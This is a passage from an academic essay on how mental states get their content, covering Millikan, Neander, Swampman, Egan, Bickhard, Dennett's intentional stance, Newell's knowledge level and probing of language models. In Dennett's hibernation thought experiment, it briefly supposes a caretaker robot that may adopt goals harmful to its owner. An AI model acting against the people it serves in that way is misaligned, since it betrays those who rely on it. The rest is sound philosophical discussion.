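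Paul Pietroski invented a story about which Neander's and Millikan's theories disagree. The kimu are colour-blind creatures until a mutation makes some of them respond to red. These kimu enjoy the sensation, and every morning they climb a hill to look at the sunrise. This happens to keep them away from the snorf, which hunt in the valley at dawn, so the mutation spreads. If someone plants a red flag among the snorf, the kimu will run towards it. On Neander's theory they correctly see something red, but on Millikan's their state means something like *fewer snorf this way*, which is false. Millikan accepts this, although a kimu may never have seen a snorf and might not recognise one.

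Neander's answer seems better for explaining how frogs and kimu see, since what they can detect explains when they respond. Millikan's better explains why the response survived. David Papineau and Daniel Dennett think that a frog's state may have no determinate content. That is easy enough to accept about frogs, but someone who believes there is a fly in her soup doesn't merely believe that the soup contains something small and dark.

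### Swampman's beliefs

If content comes from history, then Swampman, the duplicate of Donald Davidson that formed by chance in a swamp, has no beliefs. Davidson's friends would notice no difference when he talked about philosophy, but he couldn't be right or wrong about anything. Most people find this much harder to accept than the conclusion that his heart has no function.

Some of what he seems to think would be mistaken or empty on most theories. He can't remember Davidson's childhood, because he wasn't there, and the wife he expects to find at home isn't his. The difficult cases are simpler ones, such as looking at a tree in daylight, where it is hard to believe that nothing in him represents a tree.

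Dretske replied with a story about his old car, a Tercel. A storm in a junkyard throws together an exact duplicate of it, except that the needle on the duplicate's "fuel gauge" doesn't move when the amount of fuel changes. The gauge isn't failing, because nobody designed it to do anything, even though we would be inclined to call it broken. Dretske thought we should correct our intuition about Swampman in the same way. The comparison is persuasive about gauges, but many philosophers think that Swampman would have the same experiences as Davidson. If it seems to him that he is seeing something red, he seems to be in a state with content. Dretske answered that experience also depends on content, so Swampman wouldn't have any experiences.

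Millikan and Neander also compare their theories with the discovery that water is H2O. A liquid that looked and tasted like water but had a different chemical structure wouldn't be water, even if everyone in 1700 would have called it that. Likewise, they say, Swampman may show every sign by which we recognise beliefs and still have none. So intuitions about Swampman can't refute the theory by themselves. But chemists accepted that water is H2O because it explained so much about actual water. A historical theory of content would need similar success in explaining real creatures, and its defenders still disagree even about what the frog's state represents.

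The objection does not apply to ordinary copies of a neural network. Swampman has no history because he resembles Davidson only by coincidence, but a copied file has its settings because the original had them.

### Egan's gloss

In a comment on the blog post *Was Psychosemantics a Failure?*, the philosopher Frances Egan wrote that no available informational or teleological theory picks out content as specific as what people attribute to minds. She thinks we shouldn't expect one to. In *Brains Blog precis of Deflating Mental Representation*, a summary of her 2025 book, she says that content is a "gloss", an informal description that theorists add to a causal explanation because it is useful to them.

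Her simplest example is a system that adds. Once a scientist has mapped its physical states onto numbers, saying that the states represent numbers only restates the mapping, and Egan sees little point in asking whether they *really* represent those numbers. She treats vision the same way. A theory of early vision specifies the function that some cells compute and how their activity correlates with edges in the animal's normal surroundings. That is enough to explain why the animal usually succeeds. If scientists also call the activity a representation of an edge, they can count it as accurate when an edge caused it and mistaken when something else did.

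On Egan's view, misrepresentation belongs to the gloss. The frog's state can mean *fly* to someone who studies the frog's place in its environment, *food* to someone who studies how the frog survives, and *small dark moving thing* to someone who studies how the prey-catching mechanism works. The columns of the table then belong to different research projects, and there is no further question about which is correct.

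A reader of the summary objected that a scientist who speaks of a "prey-catching mechanism" has already interpreted the frog, so Egan can't separate the causal theory from the gloss. Egan answered that scientists do describe what they want to explain in such terms, but the explanation needn't use them. Her answer seems right for explaining why the tongue shot out. It is less clear that it works for explaining why snapping at the pellet was a *mistake*, because that question has no answer until someone chooses a gloss.

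Several philosophers who want more than a gloss have replied to Egan. In *Decoding cognitive neuroscience*, Heemskerk (2025) defends content's explanatory role and describes her gloss as a way of marketing one's research. That is a little unfair, because a scientist can't gloss the frog's state as *hawk* when it doesn't correlate with hawks. In *Vehicle realism, content pragmatism*, Mace and Roskies challenge Egan for holding both that the brain states carrying content are real and that their content depends on the theorist's purposes. They call these views "uneasy bedfellows".

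Egan's view faces a more general difficulty because she applies it to all mental states, including those of scientists. A biologist's purposes help to determine what the frog's state means, but those purposes are also mental states, so they are about frogs only relative to some gloss. Searle stopped a regress like this by giving minds original intentionality. Egan can't do that, so she needs to explain how purposes can guide the choice of a gloss before anyone has glossed the purposes themselves.

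### Errors that the system can detect

Bickhard thinks all of these theories make error too dependent on an outside observer. A biologist can compare a frog's present state with its evolutionary history and conclude that the frog is wrong. The frog can't make this comparison because it knows nothing about its ancestors. It also can't check whether its responses to pebbles depend on its responses to flies. Bickhard argues that a state can represent something *for the frog* only if the frog can at least potentially detect its own error, since otherwise it could never learn from its mistakes.

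He explains how this might work without assuming that the frog already has representations. A frog that sees a fly and the shadow of a hawk can snap at the fly or jump into the water, so something in it must register which actions are available. Something must also link each action to the internal state it should lead to, such as the state that normally follows swallowing food. When the frog snaps, it in effect assumes that its surroundings will allow that state to follow. If it ends up in a different state, the assumption was wrong, and the mismatch is a fact about the frog that can affect what it does next.

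On this account, if eating usually puts the frog into a certain state and the lead pellet doesn't, the frog's expectation has failed, whatever biologists decide about flies and food. But the failure doesn't show what was wrong. The object may not have been food, or the frog may have missed it. Bickhard says only that at least one of the assumptions behind the action was false.

Computers have detected errors in their own data for decades. UMSL's *Error Detection*, a page of course notes, describes the parity check. The ASCII code represents each character by seven binary digits, or bits. The sender adds an eighth, chosen so that the total number of 1s is odd, and the receiver counts them. The letter B needs an extra 1:

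```
                              received     number of 1s   result
B, as sent                    1 1000010         3         passes
last bit flipped              1 1000011         4         flagged
first and last bits flipped   0 1000011         3         passes, as the letter C
```

With nobody watching, the circuit can detect that a single flipped bit has made the number of 1s even, and the machine can respond by asking for the letter again. But an even number is a sign of error only because sender and receiver have agreed on odd numbers. If the sender used the opposite convention, B would arrive as 0 1000010, and the circuit would flag it although nothing had gone wrong. A receiver wired for the wrong convention would reject every good letter, and nothing in the circuit would show that the circuit itself was at fault.

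So the machine applies a standard, but the standard comes from the people who agreed on the convention. Likewise, in the last row of the example, the receiver has a C where the sender sent a B. The circuit can't detect this, but it is an error because the letter was supposed to match the one sent.

It is harder to say why the frog differs from the receiver. A receiver that requests a letter again also has an internal state that should follow, a passed check, and it can fail to reach that state, so Bickhard's conditions on detection don't exclude it by themselves. Bickhard's *The Interactivist Model* also gives an account of where standards come from, based on thermodynamics and on how some processes persist. Living things need a constant supply of energy, and a frog that keeps swallowing lead will die. A parity circuit can go without power for years unharmed, and accepting a C for a B doesn't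 harm it either. If standards come from what a process needs to continue, the frog has a standard of its own and the circuit has only its designers'. But Searle's view of the heart implies that needing something to survive isn't enough for a standard.

### What a network's activity represents

Interpretability researchers, who try to work out what happens inside neural networks, face the disjunction problem in practice. In the online dialogue *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)*, John and Steve imagine a network in which a pattern of activity usually occurs when the picture shows a horse, but sometimes when it shows a cow at night. A researcher who relies on correlations may conclude that the pattern has a mixed meaning, when it means *horse* and the network has made a mistake. John suggests looking at what training optimised the pattern to do, much as Millikan looks at what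 selection favoured. Steve points out that when a language model outputs that the earth is flat, people judge it by their own standard, though by its "own lights" the model may have predicted the next word perfectly well.

One commenter rejects the appeal to training. He thinks taking a cow for a horse is a mistake only if it leads to bad predictions, for instance about what a flashlight would reveal. This resembles Bickhard's view and is attractive for the same reason: a prediction can fail without anyone consulting the past. But the prediction that the flashlight will reveal a horse also has content, so one still has to explain why that content is *a horse* rather than *a horse or a cow that looks like one*. Bickhard avoids this problem by having the system anticipate only its own internal states.

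Jacqueline Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, set out to turn such questions into tests. She proposed three criteria for saying that a pattern of activity in a language model represents some property of its input:

| Criterion | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Information | The activity carries information about the property |
| Use | The model uses that information to perform its task |
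| Misrepresentation | The activity could, in principle, misrepresent the property |

The phrase "The keys to the cabinet" should be followed by a plural verb, because "keys" is plural. Researchers can test for information by training a probe, a small program that predicts from the model's activity whether the subject is singular or plural. They can test for use by changing the activity to the pattern that normally goes with singular subjects and checking whether "is" becomes more likely than "are". If it does, they have also produced something that looks like misrepresentation, since the subject is still plural.

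*Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) connects probes with Dretske's tradition and argues that if representing is a matter of carrying information, there is no special obstacle to language models representing the world. It also notes that information in Dretske's strict sense can't be false. A probe that is right 95 per cent of the time measures a looser connection, which allows for error. Researchers then have to find out whether the model or the probe is wrong in the other 5 per cent of cases.

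Later work has disputed the need for the misrepresentation criterion. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) includes criteria close to information and use, but treats misrepresentation as redundant for its purposes. *Representation in large language models* (2025) rejects it as a test. Harding included it because representation is supposed to explain success and misrepresentation failure, but the 2025 paper argues that neither explains anything alone. A model might represent the subject as plural and still produce "is" because of a later fault. This is a good reason to leave misrepresentation off a list of tests, but it doesn't show that a state could represent something without being able to get it wrong.

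*Representation in large language models* also objects that Harding ties representation to a particular task, so we can infer less from what a pattern represents in one task about what the model does in others. That is a real drawback, but the task also helps to answer the disjunction problem. If the pattern for *singular* occurs after "The keys to the cabinet", one could say that it misrepresents the subject or that it correctly represents the nearest noun, "cabinet". Because the task is to choose the right verb, the first description fits better. However, training rewarded the model for predicting what people had written, including their mistakes. If a writer had mistakenly continued with "is missing", the pattern that led the model to predict "is" would have misrepresented the subject but still improved the model's score.

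## Dennett's intentional stance: belief as a pattern that predicts

Theories that base content on causes or history start with a state inside an animal or a network and explain what it is about. The American philosopher Daniel Dennett started with the whole system and someone who wants to predict its behavior. People constantly predict one another's behavior by assuming that others have beliefs and desires and act sensibly on them. Dennett came to hold that anything whose behavior can be reliably predicted this way has beliefs, and that having beliefs is nothing more than being predictable in this way.

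### Three ways to predict a chess computer

Suppose a woman is playing chess against a computer. *Intentional Systems* (Dennett, 1971) describes three strategies for predicting its next move. From the *physical stance*, she would use the laws of nature to work out the move from the state of the circuits. This would work in principle, but no one could finish the calculation. From the *design stance*, she would assume that the machine works as designed and follow the program's instructions herself. From the *intentional stance*, she would assume that the computer wants to win, knows where the pieces are, and will do whatever is most reasonable, so she would only have to find the best move. Dennett thought that the best chess programs of 1971 were already too complex for even their designers to predict from the physical or design stance.

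| Stance | What the predictor assumes | What can upset the prediction | Who needs it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical | The laws of nature and the machine's actual condition | A wrong measurement or calculation | The repairer |
| Design | Every part does its job | A broken part | The programmer who wants to improve it |
| Intentional | The machine works as designed, and the design suits its goals | A broken part or a poor design | The opponent |

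Suppose the computer gives up a pawn for nothing. The woman may first suspect that it has seen something she missed. Dennett points out that when somebody acts oddly, we likewise suppose first that he didn't hear or wanted something else, and only later question his rationality. If she can't find a reason for the move, she can turn to the design stance and read the program. The program may look only four moves ahead, and giving up the pawn may have pushed the loss of a rook just beyond the fourth move. In that case it works exactly as written but plays badly. If the computer later moves a bishop like a knight, which no instruction allows, the design stance fails too, and a technician has to look for a loose wire or an overheated chip.

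Dennett says we can predict a malfunction only from the physical stance, except in things designed to break. But if Kripke is right, the technician can't tell from physics alone that something is a malfunction, and needs the design stance to identify the failure before explaining it from the physical stance. And if the chip's job depends on what its designer wanted, identifying the failure also requires taking the intentional stance towards the designer.

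With the intentional stance, Dennett uses a standard of correctness to predict an answer, rather than to judge it after the fact as people usually do. He predicts that if he asked a thousand American mathematicians what seven times five is, more than nine hundred would say thirty-five. He needs no knowledge of their brains to predict this. He works out the right answer and assumes that they are good at finding it and want to give it.

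This limits how much error there can be. If most of the beliefs we attributed to a creature were false, or it rarely acted on them sensibly, we could predict nothing and would have no reason to attribute them. Dennett concludes that a system of mostly false beliefs is impossible. He also admits that the stance takes rationality for granted and so can't explain it. A theorist who relies on the stance assumes intelligence that still has to be explained, which Dennett calls taking out a loan of intelligence. The theorist can explain that intelligence only by replacing the little man in the head with mechanisms that need no intelligence.

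### McCarthy's thermostat

John McCarthy defended a similar policy in *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (1979). He thought that ascribing a belief to a machine is legitimate when it gives the same information about the machine as it would about a person, and useful when it also helps people understand, predict, repair or improve the machine. He suggested that a thermostat can believe that the room is too cold, too hot or all right, but that it has no beliefs about the weather or the battle of Waterloo and doesn't believe that it has beliefs.

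McCarthy gave an example from his own heating system. When it was too hot upstairs, he could ask whether the upstairs thermostat wrongly believed that it was cold there, or whether the furnace's thermostat wrongly believed that the water was cold. Neither thermostat was wrong. A controller had tried to shut off the hot water, but a valve was stuck. Talking about beliefs helps because it separates a false belief from a failed action, and the two call for different repairs. But an engineer could make the same distinction by asking whether the sensor or the valve was faulty, so talk of beliefs helps him very little. McCarthy agreed that it is most useful for machines whose structure people don't fully know. He didn't regard it as a substitute for knowing how a machine works, and he turned to the design stance in *Taking the Design Stance to Language and Intentionality* (McCarthy, 1990).

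### The vending machine that moved to Panama

If a thermostat can have a false belief, something must determine what it believes. In *Evolution, Error and Intentionality* (1988, first published 1987), Dennett addresses this with the example of an American drinks machine that accepts quarters. A quarter puts the machine's coin detector into a state Dennett calls Q, and so does a metal slug of the right size and weight. The response to the slug is a mistake, although the laws of physics made the detector respond as it did. According to Dennett, the device is a detector of quarters, rather than of quarters-or-slugs, only because of what its designers, owners and users want from it.

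Now suppose somebody installs the same device in a drinks machine in Panama. Between 1966 and 1984, American mints struck Panama's quarter-balboa from the metal stock they used for quarters, and ordinary vending machines can't tell the two coins apart. The detector goes into the same state as before, but different cases now count as mistakes:

| What the customer inserts | Accepting it in the United States | Accepting it in Panama |
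|---|---|---|
| A US quarter | right | wrong |
| A quarter-balboa | wrong | right |
| A slug | wrong | wrong |

The timing of the change depends on how the device came to be in Panama. The detector may have accepted quarters for ten years, and a counter inside it may still show the total, when a Panamanian inserts the first quarter-balboa. Dennett says that accepting this coin is already correct if the local Pepsi franchise chose the device for its ability to detect quarter-balboas. If the device arrived in Panama by accident, its first response there means nothing, and later responses will mean "quarter-balboa" only once somebody notices that the device is useful and gives it the job. Inspecting the device would not reveal which of these had happened.

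Dennett expects Searle, Fodor and Kripke to accept all this, because the coin detector is an artefact and they think its meaning is derived. They disagree with him about people. He imagines taking a man to a planet where animals called schmorses look exactly like horses. On seeing one, the man may wrongly think it is a horse, or he may for the first time correctly think it is a schmorse. Believers in original intentionality hold that there is a fact about which thought he has, even if nobody can discover it. Dennett thinks the rules for the coin detector also apply to the man, and that they may not settle which thought he has.

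His argument for this starts with a robot. Suppose you want to live in the twenty-fifth century, so you have yourself put into hibernation until 2401. You build a robot to carry your capsule, find energy and avoid danger for over four hundred years. It has to make its own plans and bargain with other robots, and it may even adopt goals that harm you. The argument then runs roughly as follows:

1. However clever the robot is, its states have only derived meaning, because you built it for your own purposes.
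2. People stand to natural selection much as the robot stands to you, since selection shaped them as machines for preserving genes.
3. Therefore people's states have only derived meaning too.
4. Natural selection has no thoughts that anyone could consult, so if two accounts of what it selected something for are equally good, no further fact decides between them.
5. Therefore there is sometimes no fact about what a person's thought means, or about whether it is mistaken.

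Dennett's opponents accept the first premise, but they could give it up. Dretske thought a robot could acquire meaning of its own by learning. Dennett replies, following Fodor, that no definite point ends the learning period and fixes what the robot's states mean from then on.

The third step is less secure than it looks because it uses "derived" in a different sense. The detector's state came to mean something else when a franchise holder gave the device a new job, but nobody can change what a person is thinking just by putting him to a new use. Dennett can answer that selection also gives old parts new jobs, as when a bone in the panda's wrist became a sort of thumb. But that change happened through the bone's effects on pandas over a long history, without anyone interpreting it. So the argument gives people a reason to doubt that they always know what their own thoughts mean, but it doesn't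 show that an observer gives those thoughts their meaning.

Dennett's conclusion is easier to accept in a more ordinary example. Suppose a tribe uses the word "glug" for the explosive gas in its marshes, which has always been methane. A visitor shows them acetylene, and they call it glug. They are mistaken if "glug" means methane, but right if it means any gas in methane's chemical family. They know no chemistry, and nothing they have said or done favours either meaning. Dennett says that no fact settles which meaning is correct. That seems right, but it doesn't follow that no fact settles what a chemist means by "methane".

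### When a pattern is real

In 1971 Dennett declined to say whether chess computers *really* have beliefs, since the predictions would be the same either way. This made beliefs sound like fictions. In *Real Patterns* (1991), he argues that beliefs are real in the same way as a pattern in data.

His example is a set of printed frames, each with ten rows of ninety dots. In every row, ten black dots alternate with ten white ones, but the printer adds random errors. Part of a row might look like this:

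```
without noise   ##########..........##########..........##########
with noise      ####.#####....#.....########.#..........###.######
```

Anyone who wants to transmit a frame can report the colour of every dot, which takes 900 bits. It may be cheaper to state the rule ("ten black, ten white") and then list the exceptions. If the noise changes a proportion p of the dots, the most efficient list takes about 900 × H(p) bits on average, where H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p):

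| Dots changed | Bits for the exceptions | Bits for the full frame |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 73 | 900 |
| 10% | 422 | 900 |
| 25% | 730 | 900 |
| 50% | 900 | 900 |

The rule takes a few more bits. At 25 per cent the description is still shorter than the full frame, but at 50 per cent it is slightly longer, and the pattern is gone. On Dennett's definition, a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than the full list, whether or not anybody can produce it. If somebody converted the dots into a string of digits and letters, people would probably not see the pattern, but it would still be there.

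The mathematician John Conway's Game of Life, played on a grid of cells that are on or off, brings this closer to beliefs. At each tick, a cell with exactly two neighbours on stays as it is, a cell with exactly three is on, and any other cell is off. Applying this rule predicts every cell perfectly. But people who watch the grid soon talk about larger things, such as gliders, which are groups of five cells that travel diagonally across it. In principle, one could build a computer from such parts and have it play chess. Dennett reports an estimate of about ten trillion cells for a self-reproducing machine that contains a universal computer. To predict White's next move, an observer could calculate the state of all those cells for hundreds of thousands of ticks, or she could work out the best move and expect the program to play it. The second method might fail if the program plays imperfectly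 or a stray glider damages the machine, but it saves an enormous amount of work.

Dennett likens beliefs to centres of gravity. One critic told him that centres of gravity are useful fictions, because the earth doesn't really pull on a single point in the moon. Dretske told him that they are perfectly real. Dennett compares centres of gravity with the centre of the smallest sphere that would contain every sock he has ever lost, a point that is just as well defined but useless. He thinks that if we call centres of gravity real and ignore the sock point, it is because centres of gravity help us describe real forces.

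For Dennett, "she believes it is raining" is true if it describes a pattern in what she does and would do, and false otherwise. He disagrees with those who regard beliefs as useful fictions and think the sentence is strictly false but convenient to say. Astrologers also find elaborate patterns in events, but he remarks that people have got rich only by selling these patterns, never by betting on them. Beliefs also make a difference to what happens. A "Free Lunch" sign will fill a restaurant better in New York than in Tokyo, and what passers-by take it to mean predicts the crowd better than the colour of the lettering does.

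The test explains why the thermostat is a poor example of a believer. Describing its three beliefs takes about as many words as describing how its switch works, so the intentional stance barely shortens the description. For the chess player made of cells, it makes the description vastly shorter. Having beliefs then seems to be a matter of degree, which McCarthy could accept but Searle could not.

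### Two observers and two lists of errors

Suppose Jones and Brown are betting on the next dot in a noisy frame. Jones uses the simple rule and expects to be wrong quite often. Brown has found some order in what Jones calls noise, so he is wrong only 5 per cent of the time, but his rule takes much longer to apply. Brown may say that his pattern is the real one, but Jones can answer that he is getting just as rich because he has time to place more bets. Dennett thinks both patterns are real, and that how much error to tolerate for the sake of simplicity depends on how quickly one has to decide and how dangerous mistakes are.

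He says the same about interpreting people. Jones and Brown might attribute slightly different beliefs to a woman called Ella. They usually make the same predictions, but one may expect her to order steak when the other expects lobster. Each is sometimes right when the other is wrong, and each dismisses his own failures as noise. Donald Davidson had compared such differences to those between Fahrenheit and Celsius, which describe the same temperatures in different numbers. Dennett thinks the comparison understates the problem, because Jones and Brown disagree about what will happen, possibly in matters of life and death. If neither predicts better in the long run, he says, no deeper fact settles what Ella believes. But an interpretation that survives only by adding ever more far-fetched beliefs is wrong.

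In a footnote, Dennett recalls an example in which two people agree exactly about what a device will do but think it is running different programs. Both think it occasionally makes errors, but they disagree about which outputs are errors. Dennett says that the question of which program it is really running has no answer.

Kripke would agree about a device that nobody designed, but he held that a calculator from a shop has a correct program, the one its designers intended. Dennett thinks that even then the maker's intention is one historical fact among others and does not settle what the object is for. He imagines somebody who tries to make a pocket watch and produces a useless watch that is a superb paperweight. This view suits objects that people have put to a new use, such as the detector in Panama, better than it suits a calculator that everybody uses for sums. If such a calculator shows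 126 for 68 + 57, an interpreter who calls this the correct output of some other program has found a pattern, but it is of no use to the owner, who can still return the calculator as faulty.

### Real beliefs and as-if beliefs

Searle objects that people sometimes attribute mental states to things without meaning it literally. When they call a dry lawn thirsty, they are describing it *as if* it had a desire, whereas a thirsty woman actually has one. He thinks that as-if intentionality is not intentionality at all, and that Dennett has no way to distinguish it from real intentionality.

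Dennett's test does exclude the lawn, since we can predict no more about what it will do from "it wants water" than from "it is dry". Molecules are harder to exclude. According to a biochemistry textbook, a certain enzyme "corrects its own errors" and so gets only about one case in 3,000 wrong. Dennett agrees that the enzyme has no idea what an error is, but argues that natural selection preserved its checking *because* the checking removed errors, so there was a reason for it long before anyone could think of that reason. He believes that human purposes grew out of reasons like this one, which nobody had in mind.

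Searle can accept that history and still say that the woman now has something the enzyme lacks. His Chinese room is a similar objection. We could predict the room's answers by attributing an understanding of Chinese to it, even if Searle is right that real understanding is missing. Dennett doubts that anything is missing, so the example can't settle their dispute. Searle's objection seems stronger for thirst, which involves a feeling that predictions leave out, than for the belief that Lima is in Peru, which people can hold for years without feeling anything.

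### A machine that looks up every answer

In 1981 Ned Block described a machine meant to show that behaviour isn't enough for intelligence. Programmers list every sensible English conversation that could fit within an hour. When a judge types something, the machine finds a conversation on the list that begins with those words and prints the next line. It continues like this, replying as sensibly as a person would. Block says it has the intelligence of a toaster, because the programmers did all the thinking.

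Dennett answered that nobody could build the machine. If the judge types only twenty times and has a thousand sensible things to type each time, there are 10⁶⁰ possible sequences, far more than there are atoms in the earth. This is a good reason to think that any actual machine that converses so well is doing something cleverer than looking up answers. Dennett's answer doesn't defeat Block, who was arguing about what intelligence is and needed only a possible machine.

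Dennett's definition of a pattern makes Block's point harder to avoid. The description "it says what a sensible person would say" is vastly shorter than the list, so by that definition the pattern of a believer is really there in the machine's behaviour. Dennett must either accept that Block's machine has beliefs or add a condition about how the behaviour is produced.

The reasons for trusting the intentional stance may already include a condition of the second sort, since a careful predictor relies on more than the pattern in a thing's past behaviour. Worden (2026), in *AI and World Models*, imagines a program that multiplies by looking up products in a huge table whose origin nobody knows. If it passes 120 tests, he says, people have grounds to trust it on those 120 problems and no others. Block's machine deserves more trust, but only because people wrote every entry to be sensible. Dennett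 said that the intentional stance is useful when there is reason to think that a thing is well designed, whether by engineers or by natural selection.

### Whether a stance needs someone to take it

People seem to need beliefs in order to adopt a stance. Jonathan Bennett, in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, notes that critics have attacked, often intemperately, the idea that intentionality is rooted in a stance we are free to adopt or not. The blog post *The Intentional Stance* (2014) complains that the approach has us "chasing our tail". If a computer has beliefs only because a woman treats it as having them, she must have beliefs about the computer. If she has those only because someone else treats her as having them, the explanation never ends.

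Dennett's 1971 wording invites this objection, because it makes whether something counts as an intentional system depend on how somebody sets about predicting it. His 1991 definition avoids the objection, because a pattern is real if a shorter description *exists*, even if nobody has thought of it. So the woman had beliefs before anybody tried to predict her, just as the frame had its stripes before anyone looked at it.

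Dennett also argues that such abilities need not rest on earlier understanding. In *Darwin's "strange inversion of reasoning"*, he credits Turing with the discovery that a perfect computing machine need not know what arithmetic is. Similarly, an animal might exploit a pattern in another's behaviour without a concept of belief. Many fish, for example, prepare to flee when they detect a shape that is symmetrical about a vertical line, which in nature usually means that another animal is facing them. The ability to take the intentional stance could have developed gradually from such beginnings.

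This stops the regress, but Dennett says that if two patterns fit Ella equally well, the choice between them is up to the observer. The observer's reasons for choosing may also be open to two interpretations. That is less damaging than an endless regress, because the pattern that Jones and Brown agree on doesn't depend on either of them.

### Quasi-beliefs and chatbots

A chatbot might say Lima is the capital of Peru, rely on this when it plans a trip, and correct a user who says the capital is Cusco. In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models* (2025), Chalmers calls such a state a *quasi-belief*. A system quasi-believes something if one can interpret its behaviour as that of something that believes it. He says this leaves open whether language models have beliefs. Researchers can discuss what a model quasi-believes without first settling whether Searle was right. In a talk in May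 2026, Chalmers described the models people talk to as "at least quasi-agents".

If the chatbot consistently acted as though Cusco were Peru's capital, it would have a false quasi-belief, which is a kind of error, whatever its developer wanted from it. Chalmers attributes quasi-beliefs to a virtual entity tied to the memory of one conversation, not to the model as a whole. The same model could therefore have this false quasi-belief in one conversation and not in another.

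Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, objects that the notion is too generous. ELIZA, Joseph Weizenbaum's 1960s chatbot, often turned users' statements into questions, so one could say that it quasi-desired to know more about them. Congdon thinks that ELIZA and a language model differ in more than degree, and that philosophers will eventually have to say whether a model's quasi-beliefs are beliefs. Dennett's test offers a partial answer. We can predict ELIZA's replies better from a few rules for rearranging sentences than from any desire, but nobody can predict a language model's replies by going through its billions of numbers. This is still a difference of degree, but such differences can be large, as between a thermostat and a chess player.

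Attributing beliefs to a model is only worthwhile if it predicts what the model does. Goldstein and Levinstein defend belief-desire explanations of language models against several objections, but call the data "not decisive". Whether a model has a quasi-belief depends only on its behaviour, but researchers may also look inside the model. According to The Decoder, Chalmers has argued that they should try to identify what AI systems believe and want, and not only which concepts they represent.

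Shanahan (2022), in *Talking About Large Language Models*, warned that describing chatbots with words such as "knows" and "believes" encourages people to see them as more human than they are. He recommended regularly reminding ourselves how the systems work, which amounts to returning from the intentional stance to the design stance.

Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, argue that treating chatbots as minds can be a "cognitive illusion" that biases how users interpret the answers. They point out that even simple shapes can give the impression of a mind. In a classic experiment, people described an animation of moving triangles and circles as a scene of pursuit and conflict. Cappelen and Dever argue that the impression of talking to someone soon fades with ELIZA but survives long conversations with language models. Freire and colleagues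 reply that models can become less accurate as conversations go on, and that even a consistent model might merely strengthen the illusion.

Dennett could accept most of this. He based belief on successful prediction, not on how natural it feels to see a mind, and a model that becomes less reliable as it talks is harder to predict as a rational agent. He would resist the last point, because if the model stays consistent and the predictions keep coming true, the pattern is there, and he would ask what more a real belief requires.

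Fenoglio (2026) holds in *Asymmetric Communication* that no amount of successful prediction would be enough. In his view, only people enforce correctness in a conversation with a model, because the model makes no commitments and nobody can hold it to account. Being committed to a claim means having a place in a practice where others can challenge and sanction you, and no test of behaviour can show that a system has such a place. This is plausible for responsibility, but it doesn't count against the intentional stance as a way of predicting, since the woman at the chessboard can beat the computer without holding it to account.

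The intentional stance is most likely to mislead users after something has gone wrong. When the chess computer gave up its pawn, it made sense to look first for a reason it might have had. A user who finds that a chatbot has invented a reference may do the same and assume it misremembered a real one. He may then ask it to think harder and get another invented reference. If he switched to the design stance, he would remember that training rewarded plausible text and look the reference up himself.

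## What it would take for a machine to know something

A library stores a great deal of information but doesn't know any of it. It may hold one atlas that gives Lima as the capital of Peru and a misprinted one that gives Cusco. The library doesn't contradict itself, because it doesn't take either atlas to be right.

A thermometer in a greenhouse can be right reliably rather than by luck, since it would show a lower number if the air were colder. But it does nothing with the number. A gardener who reads −1°C on it believes that the greenhouse is freezing. She combines this with other beliefs, such as that frost kills tomatoes, and lights the heater because she wants to save hers. As long as the thermometer works, she also knows that the greenhouse is freezing.

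Some philosophers, called reliabilists, think knowledge is true belief that comes from a reliable source. On their view, the thermometer lacks knowledge because it is reliable but has no beliefs. A language model stores information, as the library does, and its answers on some subjects are very reliable. Whether it knows anything therefore depends on whether it has beliefs and whether reliable true belief is enough for knowledge.

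### Newell's knowledge level

The computer scientist Allen Newell thought that machines could know things, and that researchers in artificial intelligence already relied on this idea without having said what it meant. *The Knowledge Level* (Newell 1980, an address best known in the version printed in 1982) defines knowledge as whatever an observer can ascribe to an agent to work out its behaviour from a "principle of rationality": if an agent knows that one of its actions will lead to one of its goals, it will select that action. If an observer ascribes to the gardener the goal of saving her tomatoes and the knowledge that the heater will save them, the observer can predict that she will light it. As with Dennett's intentional stance, the observer doesn't need to know how the agent works inside.

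Newell denied that knowledge is a structure in the agent's memory. A chess player who looks at a position may know that her queen can take a pawn, that it still could if a bishop moved, and so on without any obvious end. She can't have stored all of this, but she has a finite set of symbols and processes that can produce each fact when she needs it. The library has symbols but no such processes. It also has no goals and can't act, so it isn't an agent, and on Newell's theory only agents have knowledge. The thermometer lacks knowledge for the same reason, but Newell thought some animals have it.

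The definition seems to make knowledge relative to an observer, because it refers to what an observer can ascribe. But Newell insisted that the levels at which we describe computers are "not just a point of view". Not every electronic circuit can be described as a logic circuit, so having such a description is a fact about the circuit. Likewise, if we can predict what a system does from its knowledge and goals, that is a fact about the system. Dennett calls patterns real for a similar reason.

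Newell admitted that his theory's predictions are often poor. The theory implies that someone who knows a set of axioms also knows everything that follows from them, which nobody does. He defended it as only an approximation. It is good for predicting that a person who knows arithmetic can add a column of numbers, but bad for predicting whether she remembers a telephone number she has just looked up.

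If Newell meant to capture the ordinary notion of knowledge, a more serious difficulty is that his definition doesn't mention truth. Suppose the gardener wrongly thinks that the heater has fuel. An observer can predict what she will do by ascribing to her the knowledge that it has fuel, but she can't know this, because it is false. Newell's "knowledge" is therefore closer to what philosophers call belief. He also set aside, in a footnote, the idea that a rational agent must be able to give reasons for what it does. A machine could have knowledge in his sense and still fail the tests that some philosophers set for belief or knowledge.

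### Grasping that one could be mistaken

Donald Davidson argued in "Thought and Talk" (1975) that nobody can have a belief without understanding that it might be mistaken. He developed the argument in "Rational Animals" (1982) with the example of a man who believes there is a coin in his pocket, empties the pocket and finds none. Davidson said that to be surprised, the man must be aware of a contrast between what he believed and what he now believes, which requires the concept of a belief as something that can be true or false. Davidson thought that creatures acquire this concept only by communicating in language, and concluded that creatures without language have no beliefs.

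Davidson's opponents can point to a dog in a story by Norman Malcolm. The dog chases a cat toward an oak, but the cat swerves at the last moment and climbs a maple. The dog barks at the oak, and most people would say it thinks the cat is up there. Davidson asked whether the dog also believes that the oak is a tree, or that it is the oldest tree in sight. We can't say, and he took this to show that we can't identify any definite belief that the dog has.

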